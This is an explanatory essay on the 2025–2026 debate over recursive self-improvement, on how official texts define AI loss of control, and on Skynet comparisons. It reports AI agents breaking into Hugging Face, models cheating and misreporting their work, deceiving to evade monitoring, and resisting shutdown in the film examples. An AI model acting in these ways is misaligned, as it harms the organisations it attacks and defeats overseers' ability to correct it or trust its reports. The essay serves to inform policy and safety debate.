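Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made a less conditional claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published that September. They argued that developers grow AI systems without knowing how to give them particular goals, so a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue something else and kill everyone in the process. They wanted an international treaty to stop the work. Most of their case concerns control and would still matter if progress were slow. Conitzer notes that in the book's story, an AI gets round its safeguards because they look for bad thoughts in human terms and the AI comes to think in different concepts.

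In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The ban went further than the safety measures the institute had wanted for such work in 2017.

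### Warnings from inside the companies

The next large appeal was more modest, and its signatories had more influence over AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Of the 1,134 people on the public list on 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, and 267 had signed anonymously. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

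In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that the pace of development might have to be managed. They find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. Their employer, a think tank called the Institute for Progress, judged that the evidence points to rapid progress towards automation, but that people understand much less about how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation.

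The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down, so people could sign it and carry on with the work that worried them. The lack of a commitment fits Conitzer's analysis of rivals, in which a company that holds back alone may achieve nothing except losing its lead.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, so this was a notable change. He announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's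 nonprofit.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

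Investors were meanwhile funding the work these people feared. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports a warning from Pachocki, and also that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million to pursue self-improving AI.

Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, calling fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, did not think something new was happening. He told the same reporters that developers had for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models train better ones had brought small improvements but no big creative leaps. The two may have been describing different things, since companies use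 "recursive self-improvement" both for any help from AI in developing models and for AI doing the whole job.

### The September paper

On 28 September, 22 researchers set out the argument at length in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*.

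The mechanism is the software feedback loop from Forethought's example, on a much larger scale. Once AI systems can do expert research at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, up from the thousands such companies employ now.

Chan and colleagues then ask what could stop the loop.

| Possible limit | Evidence discussed | Their reading |
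|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI | Probably would not prevent an explosion |
| Computing power for experiments | Fatal if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs | Mixed |
| Training data | Internet text is running short, but models can learn from checkable tasks in mathematics and programming | Varies by field |
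| Tasks that are hard to automate | Economic models, with little data on which tasks these are | Need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough |
| Slow steps such as training runs | Runs can take three months or more, and further training of an existing model may avoid some of the delay | No direct evidence |

If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, they calculate, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The result is sensitive to r. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of doublings (β = 1 and a first doubling in six months), a tenfold increase in pace takes about 12 months at r = 1.9 and 42 months at r = 1.2. If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, ability would have to grow 100,000-fold before the pace rose tenfold.

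The paper gives no overall probability that the loop would get past all five limits. If each limit had an independent 20% chance of stopping it, that probability would be about one in three. This figure is only an illustration. The real chances are probably linked, since AI that is good at saving computing power might also be good at shortening training runs. Eth and Davidson, two of the paper's authors, also wrote the Forethought study discussed earlier, so the paper is not fully independent support for their view of r.

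Chan and colleagues are more cautious than the headlines were. They write that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, that models still cheat and misreport their work, and that better software might not quickly speed up sciences that depend on physical experiments. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first says they predict that self-improving models "will create" such an explosion. They had written "could", and Olson later adds that they consider it far from certain.

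The paper treats loss of control as one of three dangers. As people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system could pass its faults to its successor. The second danger is that society cannot adapt in time. The paper's example is that AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The third danger is that a state or company with a sudden lead escapes every check on its power.

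The paper recommends that governments require reports on how much research AI does, consider placing auditors inside companies, and prepare ways to limit automated research. GovAI's summary describes one option as a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities. The paper acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

More information might not settle the argument. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data could fit several of their views. Reporting could still help auditors find out whether a company had stopped checking its AI's work, which matters whichever view is right.

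### October and November 2026

Conitzer met with safety researchers in October, and his working group had trouble listing the conditions under which it would be acceptable to begin recursive self-improvement. One member refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing AI from sending out probes and taking over most of the universe.

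Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, which mostly acts through computers. Others imagined AI running robot factories. A third possibility was AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Better computer security would help a lot in the first case and very little in the third.

METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled caused new alarm. The *AI 2027* group had earlier moved its forecast later, but that month it published an update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), with a title ending "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano went further, saying that AI might take over within six to twelve months and calling for a pause until alignment and security had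 improved. Mowshowitz shares much of their concern but puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November essay on the Noahpinion blog, contrasts the views of Naam and other sceptics with those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently become so good at, because both reward persistence and trying many ideas. The comparison has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's example of Go, since many ideas in AI research take far longer to check than those in mathematics or Go.

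The blog's writer doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay, he wrote that AI might design viruses that kill most people within a decade or two, and that it might hardly matter whether a person or an AI released them. If so, debating the pace of self-improvement could distract from dangers that would exist even if AI progress didn't speed up.

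In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball compared the fear of self-improvement to a climate movement that began with carbon emissions and ended up, in his view, treating energy use itself as a sickness. He thought that rules made in this spirit could hold back medicine and economic growth. But he also wrote that people who fear self-improvement had been right about a lot so far and nobody should dismiss them out of hand.

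### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish inventing new methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to adopt them. A hospital, for example, cannot reorganise itself every time a model improves, and it has good reason to be slow when mistakes could kill patients.

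Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system can do large-scale harm only if it has access to money, machines or institutions, so they would focus on restricting that access. Engineers already use limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs with other unreliable systems, and none of these requires solving alignment first. They expect that companies will rarely put a badly misaligned system in charge of anything important, because it will already have failed at less important work.

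The argument about adoption is strong for hospitals and courts but much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it. An explosion could therefore begin inside a company before the rest of the economy had changed much. The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. OpenAI had not put its agents in charge of anything, and they gained power by breaking in. But tighter permissions and a quicker response to alerts, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would probably have stopped them.

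The camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In a passage that Conitzer quotes, Favaro and Clark wrote for Anthropic that even after recursive self-improvement, more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" any sooner. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with members of the *AI 2027* team. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed about how likely such systems were and how soon they might arrive.

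### Distraction, marketing and competition

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers answered the 2023 pause letter by saying it drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from harm that companies were already doing, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few firms. In June that year, the journal Nature argued in an editorial that talk of an AI doomsday was hindering efforts to deal with present risks.

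Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential danger made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has only a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't show whether concern about catastrophe diverts ministers' time or research budgets, which are limited, from present harms. Some remedies address both kinds of risk. An auditor inside a company, for example, could look for discrimination as well as for agents breaking their rules.

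Another objection is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI research group, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. Strict rules would cost a small rival more than they would cost Google.

Companies do have this interest, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it warned about its own progress. But the theory does not explain the warnings of Good, who had no AI product, or of academics such as Bengio. It explains Coxon's even less well, since he left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. Conitzer finds it odd to market a product by saying how much damage it can do, and many of the employees who raise concerns seem sincere to him. The motive behind a warning, whether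 sincere or self-interested, does not settle whether it is true.

Outsiders can run small tests themselves. Conitzer gave a commercial AI system a single instruction to train a language model from scratch. It did so, then improved the model when he asked. The new model was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. His experiment shows that an AI can carry out many of the steps in making a model, but not whether it could make one better than itself.

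Jensen Huang, who leads Nvidia, the supplier of chips to most AI companies, said in a January 2026 podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, and that pessimism scared off investment that would make AI safer and more useful. He also thought that companies asking governments for more regulation had a conflict of interest. Nvidia has one too, because it would sell fewer chips if development slowed. Some investment improves safety, but OpenAI's investment in persistent, cooperative agents produced the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

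Trump's objection is about China. At the United Nations in September, he rejected what he saw as a globalist plan to control AI and said that whoever wins at superintelligence wins overall, according to Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*. China could take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, which is a serious argument against acting alone. It is a weaker reply to the employees, who asked in their letter for an international effort. It also assumes that the winner would control what it had built. Chan and colleagues add that the prospect of a decisive lead might push a rival to threaten or attack first.

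The debate has spread beyond the countries where most of these companies work. In November 2026 Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, argued in South Africa's Mail & Guardian that governments should not allow recursive self-improvement until people can reliably limit its computing power and autonomy. He complained that a few companies and governments were asking everyone else to share the risk of their race.

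### What surveys and polls measure

People on both sides cite numbers for the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but there is no record of AI extinctions and no tested theory of how one would happen, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill with very unlikely events, because so few of those ever occur. The objection applies equally to a confident estimate near zero, so it doesn't justify ignoring the danger, but it does support policies that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates.

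Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The largest survey of researchers illustrates how wording affects answers. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. Grace's team asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but gave different respondents one of three wordings of the cause.

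| Wording of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19% |

The last figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI advances might lead to disaster. Naming a specific cause probably made disaster easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities, so a campaigner can truthfully quote either 5% or 19% from the same survey. Disempowerment also includes outcomes in which everyone survives.

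Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half of those asked thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. AI experts don't always know the arguments about control, though. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

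The general public's answers can vary even more with how the question is asked. As part of the tournament project, researchers asked American college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When the researchers asked for odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of other rare events, the median was about 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. Few of these people can have had a firm estimate before they were asked.

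Opinion polls are steadier but depend on wording too.

| Poll of US adults | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | Worry about AI's negative effects in daily life | 72% worry little or not at all |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | A pause on some AI research, with a note that experts disagree | 51% for, 25% against |
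| YouGov, April 2023 | Several versions | A pause on some AI research | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% chose "never" or "not until proven safe and controllable" |

The first two results are compatible, because someone can be troubled by the possibility of extinction and rarely think about it. Telling people that experts disagreed seems to have lowered support for a pause by seven to ten points, though a majority still supported one. The 64% includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would welcome it once it was proven safe, so it overstates support for a permanent ban.

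The word "control" means different things in different polls. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 55% of 5,410 American adults and 57% of 1,013 AI experts wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. The question was about everyday choices, such as whether software screens a job application, so someone could want more of that kind of control without fearing that AI will escape its makers.

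## How official texts define loss of control

Governments use the word "control" almost as loosely as pollsters do. Official texts differ in what they mean by loss of control, and some attach legal duties to it. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named it as a risk for the meeting to discuss, along with misuse and harm to society. By the end of September 2025, a European Union (EU) code listed it among four major risks that developers should assess, and a Californian law made some cases of it reportable.

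### From a scenario to a legal category

Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research for governments. It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control" and there is "no clear path" to regaining it. The word "anyone's" excludes cases such as theft, where a developer loses control of a copied model but the thieves running it still control it.

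The same report distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push them into this, since a company that checks everything may fall behind. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. A person could also cause this on purpose, by telling a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later instructions. Some AI researchers think humanity should cede control to superior AI.

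The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the definition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose rogue agents have spread through a power company's computers. If engineers know that the only remedy is to replace every machine, they have a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control, so the case fits the 2026 wording better than the 2025 wording. If nobody knows how to remove the agents until someone finds a cheap fix a week later, the case fits the 2025 wording during that week but never fits the 2026 wording.

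The 2026 edition also limits its analysis to active loss of control and leaves the passive kind partly to a section on human autonomy. In the scenarios it analyses, an AI system must be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and have the access it needs to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, keeps the older wording about "no clear path" and expressly includes people passively ceding control.

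The European Commission published the EU code in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because the code deals with a risk, nobody has to show that control has already been lost. The definition also does not require the loss to be permanent or catastrophic. The code lists self-improvement, the autonomous creation of AI models, misalignment and deception among the possible causes.

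Companies that sign the code must assess this risk before they release a model, reduce it if it is unacceptable, and then assess it again. Signing is voluntary, but the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting expected these rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

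California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an AI policy database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), loss of control of a frontier model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would not meet that condition. The law requires a state department to review three of its definitions every year, but they concern which models and developers the law covers.

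Other parts of SB 53 deal with some of the same behaviour under different names. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way this can happen. That wording refers specifically to the developer and the user, whereas the test in the international reports is whether anyone has control.

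Company frameworks vary too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's 2026 framework concentrates on failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its AI. The framework lists autonomous AI research and detecting monitoring among the abilities that could lead to such failures. Elon Musk's xAI instead measured tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research concerns pace, so crossing it would not in itself mean losing control. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish for managing catastrophic risk, which can give a company's wording legal force.

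| Text | What counts | Must the AI misbehave? | Must it improve itself? | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International report, 2025 | AI outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | No | No, though building better AI is one of ten relevant abilities | None |
| International report, 2026 | AI outside anyone's control, with a return extremely costly or impossible | Yes, in the scenarios it analyses | No | None |
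| EU code | Risk that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No, but it is a possible cause | Assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level |
| SB 53 | No definition, but an incident must cause death or bodily injury | Not for this type of incident | No | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Meta, 2026 | Failures of the company's understanding and oversight | Evading monitors is one example | Autonomous AI research is one example | The company's own commitments |

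The EU code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The code has no separate deadline for losing control of a model. If a model copied its own weights out of secure storage, the five-day limit would apply because the code treats that as a cybersecurity breach.

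### Kinds and levels of control

The definitions disagree partly about what kind of control people had in the first place. Uuk and colleagues summarise four kinds distinguished by Roman Yampolskiy. Suppose someone tells an agent to clear space on a full disk. Under explicit control, the agent follows the order literally and may delete the only copy of the company's accounts. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and keeps the accounts. Under intention-based control, it works out that the user wants room for a new program and moves some old videos to another drive. Under delegated control, it would clear space before anyone asked, because it expects people to approve.

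An agent that interprets its orders more freely is less dangerous when given a foolish one, but it is also harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues therefore define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, after which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Yampolskiy argues that delegating everything would also mean losing control, since the system would pursue its own goals without reference to human commands.

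Chin and colleagues start from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding anything that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. A farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, however well he manages his fields. Control in this sense has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
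- They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

On this definition, people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A dispatcher who cannot overrule a delivery company's routing software has lost control of the routes, but the company may still deliver its parcels on time and be able to replace the software. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If litigants flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may be unable to establish the facts, even though every AI system did what its user asked.

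This usefully corrects the idea that control is either complete or gone. But Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably. A company could therefore still meet their definition of control by lowering its standards. For example, if it can no longer have a person read every change to its software, it could adopt the goal of having few crashes instead.

Other schemes grade loss of control by its effects. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A deviation does little harm and is easy to end. A bounded loss of control is severe, but people can still end it. A strict loss of control is severe and persistent.

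### A company that stops reading its code

Suppose a frontier AI company uses agents that propose 1,000 changes to its code each day. Its reviewers can read 200, so the company lets other agents approve the remaining 800. Nothing has gone wrong, and staff could withdraw the agents' permission to approve changes the same day.

This looks like the beginning of passive loss of control as the 2025 edition describes it, because people have delegated decisions they cannot keep up with. It does not yet meet the definition in that edition or in the Singapore document, since they can still halt the agents and have an obvious way to regain control. If the staff came to depend on the agents so heavily that nobody knew how to manage without them, it would count as loss of control under both texts, even if the agents had behaved perfectly. The 2026 edition would treat that mainly as a problem of human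 autonomy.

Under the EU code, the answer is arguable. The staff can shut the model down, but it is doubtful that they can "reliably direct" it if they never look at four-fifths of its approved work. A signatory has to assess the risk either way. The code lists the degree of human oversight and the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk to consider. If the new arrangement seriously undermined its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the company would have to update its report to the EU's AI Office. That report must also outline how the company plans to use AI to develop the model over the next six months. A bank that bought the same model and ran its code reviews the same way would have none of these duties.

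Under SB 53, no incident has occurred. But if the company is large enough, its published framework must address catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. Under Meta's framework, the company would have reason for concern because its ability to oversee its AI has weakened.

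Think-tank definitions mostly exclude the case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) restricts loss of control to models that depart from their authorised limits, but these agents have permission to approve code. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires a failure of oversight that leads to unintended consequences, and no such consequences have occurred. The case does not even count as a deviation on Apollo's scale.

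Only Chin and colleagues' definition clearly counts the case as loss of control already, and only for some of the people involved. If the reviewers want a person to understand every change, they can no longer achieve that. The company may still control what it cares about most, such as whether its product works. But if some of the unread changes are to the software that monitors the agents, the company could lose control of that too, and might not notice.

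### The cost of a broad or narrow definition

A definition that counts every decision people have stopped checking would cover much ordinary automation. Banks' fraud filters, for example, block card payments faster than employees could review them, and few people would want a return to manual checks. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has long existed. Such a broad definition is useful for studying how institutions fail, but it is a poor legal test for when to raise the alarm.

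A broad definition of loss of control could make the dangerous cases hard to find. Suppose a regulator required a report whenever a company let AI approve its own work, and received 2,000 reports a year, two of them from companies in real danger of losing control. If inspectors had time to examine only 100 reports, chosen at random, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of those two. Good information about which cases were riskiest would improve the odds, but companies would have to supply it. A broad term also confuses public debate. Campaigners could announce that loss of control had already happened, sceptics could reply that everyone had lived with it for years, and both would be right because they would be talking about different things.

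A narrow definition avoids this and suits some purposes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of the 2026 international report because catastrophic cases need a different and more urgent response. A change in code-review policy, for example, does not call for an emergency team. But the same definition works badly as a warning, because it may be hard to tell whether control can be regained until someone has tried and failed. The injury condition in SB 53 creates a similar problem. Unless another part of the law applies, the state may not hear of a loss of control until someone is hurt.

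The cost of regaining control can also grow without any event to report. In the example, 800 unread changes enter the company's code each working day. After a month of 20 working days, the backlog is 16,000 changes, which the reviewers could read in 80 working days if all other work stopped. After a year of 250 working days, it is 200,000, which would take them 1,000 working days, or four years. The company would not need to read every line, because it could test the most important parts or return to an older version. Still, going back might gradually change from inconvenient in the first month to extremely costly by the twelfth.

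Scales with several levels are meant to catch problems earlier. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, and its scale runs up to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread. A scale based on harm would still miss the company in the example, because it has caused no harm. The EU code requires companies to consider near misses, but a slow decline in oversight may not produce any, because the code defines them as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

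Regulators could avoid part of this problem by attaching duties to things that companies can measure, such as the share of changes no person has read or the time it takes to shut the agents down. The 2026 edition mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to find out whether their staff depend too much on AI. The company in the example could suspend its approval agents for a week and see whether its staff could keep the product running. If they could not, the company would learn that regaining control had become difficult, even though the agents still did not resist being switched off.

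## Skynet in the public debate

Journalists, generals and politicians often explain loss of control by mentioning Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Some use it as a warning, and others use it to make the worry look silly. The comparison fits some parts of the argument about self-improving AI much better than others.

### What happens in the first two films

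James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) covers Skynet's origin in a few lines of dialogue. A soldier from the future explains that people had connected a new defence computer to every system and trusted it to run them all. It "got smart", saw all humans as a threat, decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them, and started a nuclear war.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds dates to the story. The American military fits its stealth bombers with computers from a company called Cyberdyne, which then fly the planes perfectly without crews. Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence decisions from humans. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing Russia will fire back at the United States, and three billion people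 die.

In this sequence, people give up control before Skynet does anything wrong, because the earlier machines worked so well. The 2025 International AI Safety Report would call that passive loss of control, while active loss of control begins only when Skynet fights back.

### How the plot compares with the argument

| Element | In the films | In the technical argument | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
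| Fast improvement | Skynet learns at a "geometric rate" for 25 days | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Partial |
| Resistance to shutdown | Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off | A system may avoid shutdown because it could not reach its goal afterwards | Close |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware just before the crisis | Not needed | None |
| Hostility | Skynet sees all humans as a threat and hunts the survivors | Not needed, since a goal that conflicts with human interests is enough | Weak |
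| A single sudden moment | 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 | Possible if an AI hides its plans, but people could also lose control over years | Partial |
| Weapons | People put Skynet in charge of nuclear defence | An AI needs some way to do harm, but it might break in or persuade people to help | Partial |

Taken literally, a geometric rate means growth by the same factor in every period. In the growth model described earlier, this happens at r = 1, which is too slow for an explosion. The speed also depends on the doubling time, which the phrase does not specify. Over Skynet's 25 days, an ability that doubled every day would grow about 34-million-fold. One that doubled every week would grow twelvefold, and one that doubled every six months would grow by only 10%.

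Skynet doesn't design a better AI in these films either. The closest it comes is through time travel, when Cyberdyne bases its work on the remains of a Terminator that Skynet sent back from the future. The films therefore illustrate losing control much better than they illustrate recursive self-improvement.

Skynet most closely matches the argument in its resistance to shutdown. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, a defence network can't do its job if somebody switches it off. In the film, Skynet fights back after becoming self-aware, but the plot would work without self-awareness. An unconscious program that controlled missiles could make the same decision if it gave enough weight to keeping the defences running.

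*AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site topontiki.gr, points out that Skynet doesn't hate people but concludes that they threaten its existence. The technical argument doesn't even require an AI system to see people as a threat. A system working on a research problem might still take over computers that a hospital depends on.

The exact minute of Skynet's awakening is probably the story's most misleading detail, because a company that approves more unread code every month could lose control without any event that people would later remember. The technical argument also allows for a sudden loss of control, since an AI that hides its plans, as Nick Bostrom describes, could strike suddenly.

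### Films that fit better

In September 2026, the American radio network NPR broadcast *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, in which Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow discussed killer AI in films. Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science for NPR, chose two films in which an AI has effects its makers did not intend. One was *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer, kills most of the crew after learning that two of them may disconnect it. When the last astronaut asks to come back inside, HAL answers, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." HAL gives the mission as its reason, not its own survival, which is very close to Omohundro's argument about AI drives.

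Brumfiel's other choice was *Ex Machina* (2014). A robot called Ava wins the trust of a young programmer, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked in the building to die. Brumfiel said that viewers realise at the end that they never knew what the AI was thinking. Testers face a similar difficulty with a model that behaves well while people are watching it. Ava's human appearance makes the deception easier, but a text-only system could also deceive people.

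*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is less famous than either film but matches more of the argument. The United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war, and seals it inside a mountain so nobody can interfere. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two develop a shared language that their designers can't follow. When people cut the connection, the computers use the missiles to force them to restore it. Colossus then announces that it will rule the world to keep the peace, and orders people to build a larger computer complex on Crete. It has no robot army and does not want to exterminate anyone, but it carries out its task in a way that the people who assigned it would never have accepted.

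### "Skynet Day" and other warnings

In July 2026, an Associated Press (AP) article published by WTOP News, *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), described a new use of the name. "Skynet Day" was 22 July, when people around the world were taking in the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The AP wrote that Skynet now looked more like a forecast than a fantasy, but that the Skynet of the films was not imminent. Logan Graham, who heads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

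The name "Skynet Day" fits the events poorly. The day marks the public reaction to an attack that had built up over weeks, with no single moment like Skynet's 2:14 a.m. The agents were not building a better AI, and they showed no hatred of people. They resembled Skynet only in taking harmful actions nobody had asked for, which HAL also did.

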